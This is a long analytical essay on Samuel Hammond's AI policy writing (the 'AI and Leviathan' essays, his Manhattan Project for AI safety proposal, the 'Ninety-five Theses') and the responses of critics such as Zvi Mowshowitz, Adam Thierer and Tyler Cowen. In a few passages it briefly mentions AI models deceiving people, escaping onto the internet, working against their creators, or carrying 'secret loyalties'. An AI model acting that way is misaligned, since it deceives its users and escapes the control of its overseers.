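# Samuel Hammond on AI: His Influence and His Critics

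## The "AI and Leviathan" essays and the spread of the regime-change argument

Samuel Hammond is an economist who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington. He argues that advanced AI will bring down or remake existing Western government institutions, and that conservatives should take its dangers seriously while opposing most AI regulation. Born in Canada in 1991, he came to Washington in 2015 on a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. His FAI biography also lists work as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he remains a senior fellow. FAI began its AI programme in April 2023, and Hammond renamed it Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's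 Super Intelligence Team*, he applied the term to goal-directed AI agents that outdo human experts in several respects. This is looser than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

Hammond writes for readers who disagree with one another about AI. Accelerationists, whose online movement is called "e/acc", want it developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want stronger safeguards or regulation. A larger and quieter group, which in Hammond's view includes most of Congress, expects little to change soon. He described that group in a 2023 interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution later re-released as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. Sam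 Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Congress that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, might arrive within the decade, but Hammond recalled that Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to know about music royalties.

Hammond himself came from the accelerationist camp. He was an anarchist in his teens and says he came to value the state only after concluding that anarchy would soon collapse back into centralised government without some dramatic change in technology. Much of his 2023 writing seems to argue against the views he held when he was younger.

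### The argument of the essays

Hammond made his case in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays he wrote for his newsletter, Second Best. FAI republished them that August and September. "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign power that people accept to escape violence from one another.

Hammond opens with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up one morning with cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society can respond in three ways: people can drop their privacy norms and get used to nakedness, they can adapt by wearing lead underwear and shielding their walls, or the state can ban the glasses and build an inspectorate powerful enough to find them. Hammond rules out a fourth response, in which everybody agrees not to look, because each person gains by wearing the glasses whatever the others do. He thinks AI is already close to being such a pair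 of glasses. It can track bodies through disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal, identify people by their walk, and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

Hammond sets out the theory in the second essay. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating terms and checking that the supplier does the job. Economists call these transaction costs. When they are high, a firm does the work in-house. Hammond applies the same reasoning to states. People could in principle own rights to the air and bargain with a factory that pollutes it, but the bargaining would cost too much, so a government taxes the pollution instead. It follows that the size and shape of government depend partly on the costs of bargaining, monitoring and enforcement, and that a technology that changes those costs for everyone at once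 will change government too.

Hammond's best evidence is a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Mastrorocco and Teso used the fact that railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times to show that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. This supports Hammond's premise that the difficulty of monitoring shapes the state. But it fits poorly with his forecast, because in that case easier monitoring made the state bigger.

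Hammond concedes that AI could do the same again. He still expects liberal governments to lose ground to private organisations, which adopt AI faster and are not bound by the constitutional limits on the state. If AI produced a near-perfect lie detector, for example, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse it, but an employer could quietly run it on a recording of a worker's face. Surveillance would therefore grow mostly in private hands, unless a frightened government clamped down and built a Chinese-style system. Hammond calls either outcome a regime change, by which he means the replacement of a society's governing institutions after technology has changed the conditions they relied on, rather than the overthrow of one government.

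Hammond most often returns to the argument that AI overloads institutions. Courts, regulators and tax offices have staff and procedures for a roughly predictable volume of work, which stays down partly because lawsuits and clever tax returns are expensive to prepare. AI removes that expense, and Hammond compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by flooding it with requests, except that here every request may be legitimate.

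Hammond doesn't estimate how much AI would increase the demands on institutions, but invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose a court receives 10,000 claims a year and can decide all of them. Preparing a claim costs $500, so people with small grievances don't file. AI cuts the cost to $5, and filings rise to 50,000. The court can still decide only 10,000, so the queue grows by 40,000 a year. Someone who files at the end of the first year waits four years for a decision, and someone who files at the end of the third waits twelve. If the court doubles its productivity, the queue still grows by 30,000 a year, and the wait after three years is four and a half years. A tax office can fail even if it receives no more returns than before. If it audits 1,000 returns out of 100,000, and AI accountants make each one take four times as long to check, its audit rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.25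 per cent.

A real queue would not grow at a constant rate, because a twelve-year wait puts people off filing. Hammond expects those people to take their disputes to private arbitrators with AI judges instead. The court could also raise its fees or use AI itself. So the outcome depends on how many claims the old costs deterred and how fast the court can change its rules. Hammond has evidence only on the second point. He told Docker that American tax authorities rely on systems from the Kennedy years, and New York spent more than three years trying to approve a congestion charge amid environmental review and lawsuits.

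Hammond's model for the transfer of functions to private bodies is Uber. City commissions used to control taxis through licences and exams. Ride-hailing apps replaced these with ratings, tracking and automatic pricing, and by his figures the taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. The case is a good guide to how fast such a change can happen. It is less reliable on how far the change can go, because passengers pay Uber willingly, while the winner of an arbitration still needs a public court to make the loser pay.

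The third essay turns all this into a timeline for an America whose government hardly adapts. AI that can pass for human on most tasks becomes feasible by 2029, a date Hammond takes from the research group Epoch AI. Between 2032 and 2035, regulatory agencies lose track of the economy, tax revenue declines and the courts start to triage cases. By the end of the 2030s, Washington has become "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts". After 2040, cities turn into company towns with checkpoints, and around 2045 the engineers in one of them prepare to switch on a superintelligence, with no government left that could stop them. Hammond admitted to Docker that the ending was a little tongue in cheek. His serious point is that weaker AI wears down the institutions people will need when the most dangerous AI arrives.

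That order of events looks less likely than it did in 2023. The scenario leaves about fifteen years between human-level AI and superintelligence, but by November 2026 Hammond was writing that AI agents "may soon surpass humans in literally every cognitive domain". If he is right, the slow erosion he described has much less time to happen, and governments may face superintelligence with their old institutions largely intact and no better prepared.

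### How far the printing press is a guide

Hammond's starting assumption, or "null hypothesis", is that widespread access to powerful AI will destabilise society at least as much as the printing press did. His main example is the English Civil War of the 1640s. Cheap print let Puritans and other dissenters find one another and made every faction more aware of its opponents. Controls on the press broke down, and the quarrel between Parliament and Crown escalated into mass violence and ended with the execution of the king.

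Hammond misdates the collapse of press controls, placing it in 1643 in the essay and around 1634 in the Docker interview. The controls lapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber, which had enforced them, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The flood of pamphlets was therefore partly a result of the political crisis as well as a cause of it.

The comparison is still useful because printing changed who could organise against whom, and nobody could have predicted the result from the machine alone. Printing helped rebels, but it also helped rulers keep the records on which centralised states depend, so it gives some support to both of the futures that Hammond fears. It provides no basis for predicting how soon AI might have similar effects. About two centuries passed between the invention of the press and the Civil War, as Hammond notes, and the settlement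 that put lasting limits on the monarchy came only in 1688.

Hammond expects AI to spread faster than older automation because companies won't have to redesign jobs around it. A general AI, he told Docker, could watch someone work for an hour or two and then take over the job as it stands, using the office's existing software. He therefore predicts that AGI will probably arrive before the last fax machine disappears.

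He was more guarded two years later in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which lists employers' restrictions, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff among the things that slow adoption. The paper cites a trial in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department didn't follow up consistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Such delays in government are consistent with Hammond's thesis, which depends on the state lagging, but similar delays in private companies would weaken it. The speed of AI's effects became a main point of dispute over his later "Ninety-five Theses on AI".

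### Who took the argument up

The 2025 paper develops the essays' argument most fully. It is built around the "narrow corridor", an idea Hammond had borrowed in 2023 from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. On this view, liberty survives only while the power of the state and of society roughly balance. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes dissent, while one that grows too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. The corridor is narrow because both sides constantly try to expand, the balance point differs from country to country, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one side.

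Bullock and colleagues add detail that the essays lacked, much of it about what happens inside government. They warn that cheap monitoring could bring perfect enforcement of laws that legislators wrote expecting officials to use discretion. Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of self-driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Agencies that run on AI could also let very few people make the decisions. The paper proposes privacy technology, agencies that combine AI with human judgement, and small-scale experiments in government as remedies. Hammond, writing alone in 2023, predicted a net weakening of liberal states, but the paper describes the dangers on both sides without saying which is more likely, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

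Hammond wrote the paper with two colleagues, so it is little evidence that others took up his argument independently. Better evidence comes from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of digital products. Its co-founder Aza Raskin told Hammond, in the podcast episode *The Narrow Path*, that Tristan Harris's TED talk on AI had borrowed a little from a talk of Hammond's. Raskin also thought Hammond had taken some material on surveillance from the Center's presentation "The AI Dilemma". Raskin's account documents some influence on Harris, but its extent is uncertain because he did not specify what Harris had used or trace the phrase "narrow path" to Hammond.

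Other links show attention to the essays more than agreement with them. TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning technology think tank, devoted a podcast episode to them. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Hammond in February 2026 about flooded courts and the survival of liberal democracy. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor. He also took the theme to Congress in December 2023, telling a House subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (2023) that he studied AI's second-order effects on institutions. Most of the interest outside Congress has come from people who worry about AI's dangers, which is odd because the essays argue so closely with accelerationists.

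*Before Leviathan Wakes*, by Dean Ball, resembles Hammond's work in its title and some of its ideas, but it does not belong on this list because it is not evidence that either man influenced the other. Ball, a senior fellow at FAI and former White House adviser on AI, wrote it for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and FAI reposted it in May 2026. Like Hammond, he thinks AI may one day perform core functions of the state. But he does not mention Hammond, and he mainly fears the opposite, that national security officials will seize advanced AI and keep it from the public.

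### Where interviewers pushed back

Docker doubted that private government had to be oppressive, since a shopper who dislikes Walmart's rules can go to Target, and the state can protect that choice. Hammond agreed that this was the proper defence of the liberal model, and said the trouble with China's system was that it left people only one option. He denied that his "techno-feudalist" future had to be grim, pointing to Uber, Airbnb and privately owned airports. But he accepted that opting out might become harder as better data allowed insurers and platforms to sort low-risk people from high-risk ones. In the Forethought episode, Hammond discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in an age of abundance. A listener objected that the country was probably backing a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan.

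Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, objected to the fatalism, saying that people who treat technological change as a package deal overlook their own power to make it go better. Hammond answered that a surfer needs skill but also needs a wave, and that admitting which things come bundled together helps people choose more clearly. His policy advice leaves more room for choice than the surfing metaphor does. He told Barcay and Raskin that he would like stricter oversight of the leading AI laboratories and a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most other sectors, because the old rules no longer fit.

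Hammond's answers were weaker on whether governments can adapt in time. Docker suggested that reforming institutions might be as hard as the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hammond replied that reform at least has precedents, such as Estonia, which built digital government early. He granted that Estonia was exceptional because it had a young population and nearly a blank slate after the Soviet collapse, advantages the United States lacks. He also praised parliamentary systems for reorganising ministries easily, but when Docker asked whether Canada had handled the internet better than the United States, he called the differences small and turned to weaker states.

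Raskin pressed him on a current American example, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in its early months. Hammond had been optimistic about it beforehand but now called it "a huge mixed bag". He still maintained that reform on the necessary scale would take something like DOGE, free of the usual political constraints. He pointed to unglamorous repairs at the health department, where staff in different offices could not share files.

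The whole scenario also assumes that people will be able to control the AI, an assumption questioned in both interviews. In the third essay, alignment gets easier as models grow. Docker objected that a model can produce the right words without having learned the right values. Hammond agreed that training on human approval is not the same as alignment, and said he had partly been imagining a world in which the problem proves easy. Raskin said that newer models deceived people more often, and that the race should be to strengthen society before building something nobody knows how to control. Hammond thought deception was a solvable problem. He said even obedient AI would leave most of the hard questions open, because people want different things. He gave the example of a vengeful ex-boyfriend who sets a perfectly aligned agent to torment a woman.

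## The call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety and the accelerationist objections

In May 2023, a few months before FAI republished the "AI and Leviathan" essays, Hammond called in Politico Magazine for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Americans have demanded a Manhattan Project for many causes since the original built the atomic bomb, and Hammond conceded that few of them merit the name. He thought AI did, for two reasons. First, he regarded powerful AI that nobody could reliably control as more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he opened the essay with the fear that a superintelligent machine might start working against its creators. Second, forecasters at the time expected a weak form of AGI by 2026, which left little time for the interagency consultations and public comment periods through which Washington normally makes rules.

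He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The analogy also set him apart from those who wanted to pause training larger models. The wartime scientists had tried to master the bomb rather than delay it, and Hammond likewise wanted the government to build models more powerful than any company could profitably train, including some it had reason to think dangerous.

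Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) made the same comparison days after Hammond's follow-up. It proposed a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of safe AI before AGI arrives.

### What the project would have done

Hammond's project would first have brought together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and restrain the race between them. The companies would have had to join a public-private venture overseen by officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency, not just attend a White House meeting.

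Second, the project would have built government-owned data centres with the companies' help. These would have had the highest security, including an "air gap" (no connection to outside networks) to stop models escaping on to the internet. Third, the project would have compelled the companies to work together on safety research, and to train and test risky models inside those centres.

The fourth function was to let academics and other outsiders research interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Hammond thought the market neglected this work because few researchers had unrestricted access to large models, and no company wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that was easier to understand but performed worse. He cited an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the much weaker GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200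 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what the neuron did. The method also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it does not help check the strongest model before its release.

Finally, the government would have trained models for its own use. This would have kept sensitive data within the government and given the state a hedge against corporate power.

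Hammond sorted AI research into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could have carried on freely with "green" work, which covered nearly all existing products. "Orange" work, such as training a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, would have required confidential disclosure, safety tests and outside audits. The company also could not have released the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Companies could have done "red" work, the largest training runs, only in the government's data centres. He suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training as a rough way to tell the tiers apart.

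Hammond thought the project would need relatively little money. He estimated that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars, 120 times as much. With several billion dollars, he thought, the government could see what AI would be able to do years before the market developed those capabilities. It could also run experiments too risky for a private lab, such as deliberately training a model to behave badly.

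Hammond admitted that such a project might accidentally produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. He answered that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everyone is doomed anyway or the project will find solid evidence for shutting AI down. This argument holds only if private labs would have reached the same danger at about the same time. The project was meant to get there years earlier, so it might have hastened the disaster.

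### How far it differs from nationalisation

Under Hammond's plan, the labs would have stayed in private hands and kept their products and profits. Portside's *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*, a repost of a different Politico essay, instead argues for outright federal ownership. Hammond still wanted to compel the labs to take part, and the red tier would have barred them from training their most advanced models in their own buildings. Their future would have depended on access to government-owned machines, which comes close to public control of the most powerful models.

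A free-market commentary at OODA Loop comes closest to addressing such an arrangement. It rejects a plan modeled on the old Atomic Energy Commission, in which the government would own AI infrastructure and private firms would operate it, and favors open, market-driven experimentation. This objection applies mainly to the red tier of Hammond's scheme.

### The objections from accelerationists and free-market analysts

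No known reply from an e/acc writer or free-market analyst names Hammond's proposal. Some may exist, since accelerationists often argue in social media posts that are hard to trace. The published criticism is of government control in general, and most of it was written in response to people other than Hammond.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has made the case most persistently. A month after Hammond's essay, Thierer argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that pauses and global regulators would fail because rival countries would never comply. He was criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Hammond agreed with much of this argument. He called a worldwide crackdown implausible and thought a European plan to ban unlicensed language models would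 stifle open-source research without stopping misuse.

Thierer's doubts about controlling computing power do apply to Hammond. Thierer argued that code is intangible, that people can do AI research on consumer hardware, and that a system for tracking computers would invite mass surveillance. His point about consumer hardware fits the red tier poorly, because the largest training runs need whole buildings of specialised chips. But Hammond did not explain how officials would discover a company training a red-tier model in secret. He accepted that the threshold might have to fall as training became more efficient, which would bring more companies under supervision.

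Thierer returned to the subject in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies and reports emerged that Trump officials had discussed taking shares in them. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attacks both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, whereas officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees a threat to free speech. With Nicholas Thielman, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), he warned that Sanders's bill, which would put a 50 per cent tax on large AI and computing firms, would deter innovation and give China the lead.

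Hammond's plan included no such tax and no shares in the companies. His reply to the charge of slowing American AI was the green tier and extra public money for large models. According to the outline of *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, his May 2023 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (Wright and Hammond, 2023), he wanted many plug-ins for GPT-4, but not for GPT-5. This approach protects products built on existing models better than it protects the next generation of models. Every red-tier training run would have needed space in a government data centre, and if the centres opened late, American labs would have had to wait while Chinese labs did not.

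The plan was also open to the complaint that government control favours incumbents. Hammond would have cleared the participating companies for red work but required every American AI company to disclose its riskier research. A new competitor could therefore have had to disclose its research without being cleared for red work, and he did not say how it might join the project. The incumbents he worried about were older industries that might use AI regulation to protect themselves, a danger he returned to in the "Ninety-five Theses".

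Tyler Cowen, an economist who chairs the Mercatus Center, where Hammond began his Washington career, doubts that governments could do the work at all. The Free Press published his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" in March 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued that private companies built the strongest models even in China, that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He was arguing against Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on AI data centres, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted that the labs would become part of a government-led security project.

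Hammond's design avoids some of this, because the companies' own staff would have trained the models. The government would mainly have had to build secure data centres, which is closer to the construction and procurement work of the original Manhattan Project. But it would also have needed officials on government salaries who could judge a lab's research plans.

The problem is worse for Hammond than for most advocates of such a project, since he also argues that the American state cannot replace its old tax computers or adapt to AI in time. His answer was to keep the project "firmly outside the usual regulatory process" and run it at a speed that he said Washington had not shown in generations. This fits his later view that reform needs something like DOGE, free of the usual constraints. He describes what the project would need but gives little evidence that Congress and the agencies would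 provide it.

Cowen also worried about power. In *The AI arms race* (2026), an extract he posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the biggest danger comes from the government with the strongest AI, which might become "the bad guy", and he cited the Vietnam War as a reminder that the United States is capable of this. Hammond had wanted government models partly to balance the power of companies. His plan put the project under a civilian agency, but he said little about who would restrain the agency. The gap is odd because his essays that summer warned of a frightened state building a Chinese-style system.

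### The charge that effective altruists buy conservative support

Another objection concerns who funds AI safety work. Major funders include donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by EA money. As Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), a Fortune article, Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. She named Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest.

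Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many things besides donations could explain the gap. The EA blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and wants the benefits too.

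The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, made the accusation about conservatives directly. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the group counted $5.9 billion of EA spending over six years and claimed that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as cover. That total combines spending on left-of-centre political causes, grants to nonprofits and lobbying, so it does not measure the same thing as Weiss-Blatt's. The article is mainly about Humans First, a conservative group that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. The Center was an early recipient of Open Philanthropy money. The leader of Humans First, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, said that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center before she joined.

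Neither article names Hammond or FAI, but the accusation could easily extend to them. Open Philanthropy, a leading EA funder, recommended a grant of $552,500 to FAI for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety", which is the kind of work Hammond does. It is unclear whether the grant came before or after his essay. If it came after, it could not have prompted the essay.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also has many donors who want different things. Its published list of supporters includes two funders of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also includes the conservative Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, Stand Together Trust from the Koch network, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, and the venture capital firm a16z, a prominent opponent of AI regulation. The list gives no amounts, so it does not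 show how much the think tank depends on any of them. FAI says its staff may disagree openly and that it generally takes no institutional positions.

Money can help an argument spread without having produced it. A funder may choose people who already agree with it, and the grant then pays for more staff, papers and meetings with congressional offices. To show that money had changed Hammond's views, a critic would need evidence such as a change of position soon after a grant. Hammond was already at odds with some EA-funded groups in 2023 because he opposed pauses and broad licensing. Even proof of influence would not settle whether his argument was right. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously is no argument against it.

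### The Genesis Mission

The Manhattan Project comparison had changed meaning by the time Washington took it up. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Tegmark (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, called this a suicide race. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had described the global AI race as the new Manhattan Project.

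On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*). The Energy Department runs the mission, whose stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years (McKenzie, 2025). The plan is to train scientific models on federal datasets and create AI agents that use them. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) also lists automated experiment design and faster simulations.

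Genesis overlaps most with the last of Hammond's five functions because it gives the government its own AI systems, on what the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls a secure, unified platform. But Hammond wanted to find out whether powerful AI could be controlled, while Genesis mainly uses AI as a tool for other sciences. Its stated aims do not include compulsory disclosure by the labs or a rule about where they train their largest models. The Institute for Law & AI described the order as creating an opportunity for better oversight of research with dangerous uses, not as achieving it.

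The two also differ over money and ownership. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came during heavy cuts to research grants. Zhang objected in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that the wartime government owned the source of innovation, whereas Washington is now lining up to buy services it neither controls nor understands. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers, about twice Hammond's figure for the Manhattan Project. His hope that the state could get years ahead of the companies for several billion dollars now looks badly out of date.

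No known source links Genesis to Hammond's proposal. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, instead connects the program to the administration's AI Action Plan and to a letter Trump sent his science adviser in March 2025. Hammond had also suggested the Energy Department, but it already owned the national laboratories and their supercomputers, so others could easily have chosen it without reading him.

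## The "Ninety-five Theses on AI" and the objections from safety advocates and sceptics of rapid change

By 2024 Hammond was asking for much less control over the leading AI companies than he had in his plan for a Manhattan Project. His "Ninety-five Theses on AI", published that year in his newsletter, Second Best, call for safety tests and disclosure. He did not repeat his proposal to move the largest training runs into government data centres.

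The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI* reprints the full list, which has ten headings and covers topics from defence law to life extension. Most theses are a single sentence, and Hammond seldom argues for them. A shorter copy with the same title on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, omits several of the more provocative theses, including one that compares OpenAI's Sam Altman with the failed crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

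Under the first heading, Hammond supports oversight of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Under the second, he calls most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. These positions are consistent because he thinks the most serious dangers will come from a few very expensive models, while the main obstacles to useful AI are old laws meant for other technologies. He also doubts that Congress can write a lasting AI statute while the technology it must define keeps changing. He would rather give officials discretion over the labs and deregulate most other sectors.

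Hammond argues for deregulation partly because of the danger of perfect enforcement, which his 2025 paper with Bullock and Krier also describes. If a $500 fine reaches one offender in fifty, an offence costs $10 on average. That average rises to $500 if AI lets officials catch everyone, even with no change in the law. He concludes that cheap monitoring will make every existing rule harsher unless governments relax the rules.

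### Compute thresholds and the charge of regulatory capture

Hammond would use a compute threshold to single out the frontier labs. Such a rule applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can estimate this amount before training, commonly by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion such values and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above that threshold and share the results of their safety tests.

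Hammond argues in the theses that the usual alternative to compute thresholds, regulating AI by its use or risk as the European Union's AI Act does, only sounds friendlier to markets. A rule about AI in hiring or medicine applies to every employer or hospital that uses it, whereas a compute threshold applies to a handful of companies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and fears that it could kill everyone, answered the list thesis by thesis in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* (2024). He enthusiastically endorsed the threshold and thought its mistakes were false positives, in which a developer uses a lot of computing power on a poor model and has to fill in forms unnecessarily. This is too generous, because the threshold can also miss capable models. Training grows more efficient, as Hammond had accepted in 2023, so such models can fall below a fixed line.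 Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Hammond was right to call the threshold a temporary measure and training compute an imperfect proxy.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the law. Hammond defended it, arguing that advanced AI carries real national security risks and that even people who think AGI is distant should value being able to find out early if they are wrong. Mowshowitz would have preferred a new law, but he defended the order because he thought Congress was incapable of acting and the president had no other tool. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

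Opponents of such rules often call them regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. Hammond denies this for tests on training runs that cost $100 million or more. A hypothetical $2 million test would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run, which only a well-funded company could afford anyway, and a start-up with a $5 million model would pay nothing. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought that tests would have to cost tens of millions of dollars to become a real barrier and that companies should worry about failing them instead.

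That answers the complaint about cost but does not address the possibility that large companies will influence what the tests measure. Hammond also does not say in the theses what should happen to a model that fails. If the government can block its release, the scheme begins to look like licensing; otherwise, officials only get a warning.

### Where Mowshowitz disagreed

Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the theses, disagreed with 23 and was undecided on one, about whether consciousness serves a function. He noted that the total overstated how far he agreed with Hammond, because some theses were plain facts and others claimed only that something "may" happen. He estimated that he agreed with about 60 per cent of the non-trivial statements. Hammond added a link to the reply and posted clarifications in its comment section.

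Hammond wanted the states to modernise their own services and stay out of AI safety, where fifty sets of rules might conflict. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, and counted this thesis among the 71, but made an exception for California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hammond favoured this kind of threshold, so his objection was to a state applying it instead of the federal government. Mowshowitz considered the bill second-best, but he thought that somebody had to act, that Congress would not, and that a Californian law could serve as a template for a federal one. His main worry was that California might refuse to give way once a federal law arrived. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

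Hammond and Mowshowitz differed more sharply over AI inside government. The Biden administration had told agencies to assess AI systems that might affect people's safety or rights before using them. Hammond thought this extra process raised the risk of "systemic government failure", because agencies would fall further behind the society they govern. Mowshowitz, who admitted he did not know the area well, asked what the alternative was and thought that having no such policies would guarantee failure. Neither offered evidence. Hammond has since moved somewhat towards supporting checks. In his November 2026 announcement of the renamed FAI team, he warned that untested agents on government systems might be compromised by others with "secret loyalties".

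On jobs, Hammond relies on Baumol's cost disease. When factory workers become more productive and their pay rises, hospitals must pay nurses more to keep them, even if each nurse treats no more patients than before. Hammond expects AI to raise productivity so much that human services become very expensive, which will push the public towards AI teachers, nurses and police. He thinks technological unemployment is possible only if market capitalism collapses. Mowshowitz called this an extremely optimistic future for ordinary people, because it assumes that AI mostly makes workers more valuable. He expects AI to take both a person's job and the job that person would have moved to next.

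The disagreement depends largely on wages. Even if machines do everything better, people may still find work that isn't worth using a machine for. But that work could pay less than they need to live on. Hammond would then be right about employment, but Mowshowitz would still be right about the danger.

Hammond also argued that the spread of AI is inevitable but that superintelligence is not. He called a single, unified superintelligence an ideological goal of two or three American companies, which could instead build AI to cure diseases and solve fusion. Mowshowitz accepted that those companies had a choice in 2024, but doubted they would still have one as competition grew, and thought it would be extremely hard to avoid superintelligence altogether. Both men thought creating a superintelligence would be dangerous however easy alignment turned out to be. By November 2026 Hammond was describing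 current frontier models as already "Super Intelligent" and the subject as an urgent question of national readiness. He was using the term loosely, so he did not contradict the thesis, but he sounded less inclined to expect the companies to change course.

The argument over open source was partly about motives. Hammond wrote that the debate was mainly about Meta, which then gave away the weights of its models, and that Meta's shareholders had no interest in unleashing a hostile AI. Mowshowitz replied that advocates of open models hold deep philosophical views and deserve credit for them, and that he saw no reason owning shares would make Mark Zuckerberg more careful. Later events favour Mowshowitz on the first point, since the debate continued without Meta at its centre when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model in January 2025.

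Hammond also predicted that within two years frontier models would become so capable that even many open-source advocates would think them too dangerous to release openly. Mowshowitz gave this about a 25 per cent chance, because he expected those advocates to hold out until a catastrophe happened. The models have become more dangerous. Hammond notes that they can now exploit software flaws that went undetected for decades. It is harder to establish whether many advocates have changed their minds.

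### Safety advocates who want a pause or licences

Other safety advocates would go well beyond testing. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, the Center for AI Policy argued that companies should need a licence from a new federal office before they develop or deploy a frontier model. The office would grant a licence only if the company's planned safety and security measures were adequate for the risks.

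The proposal Keep the Future Human uses a compute threshold to stop training altogether. In its example, the US government asks companies not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations, then requires licences within about a year. A separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on running a model partly covers the computation that a training limit misses. The United States would press other countries to follow and could lift the pause if they refused.

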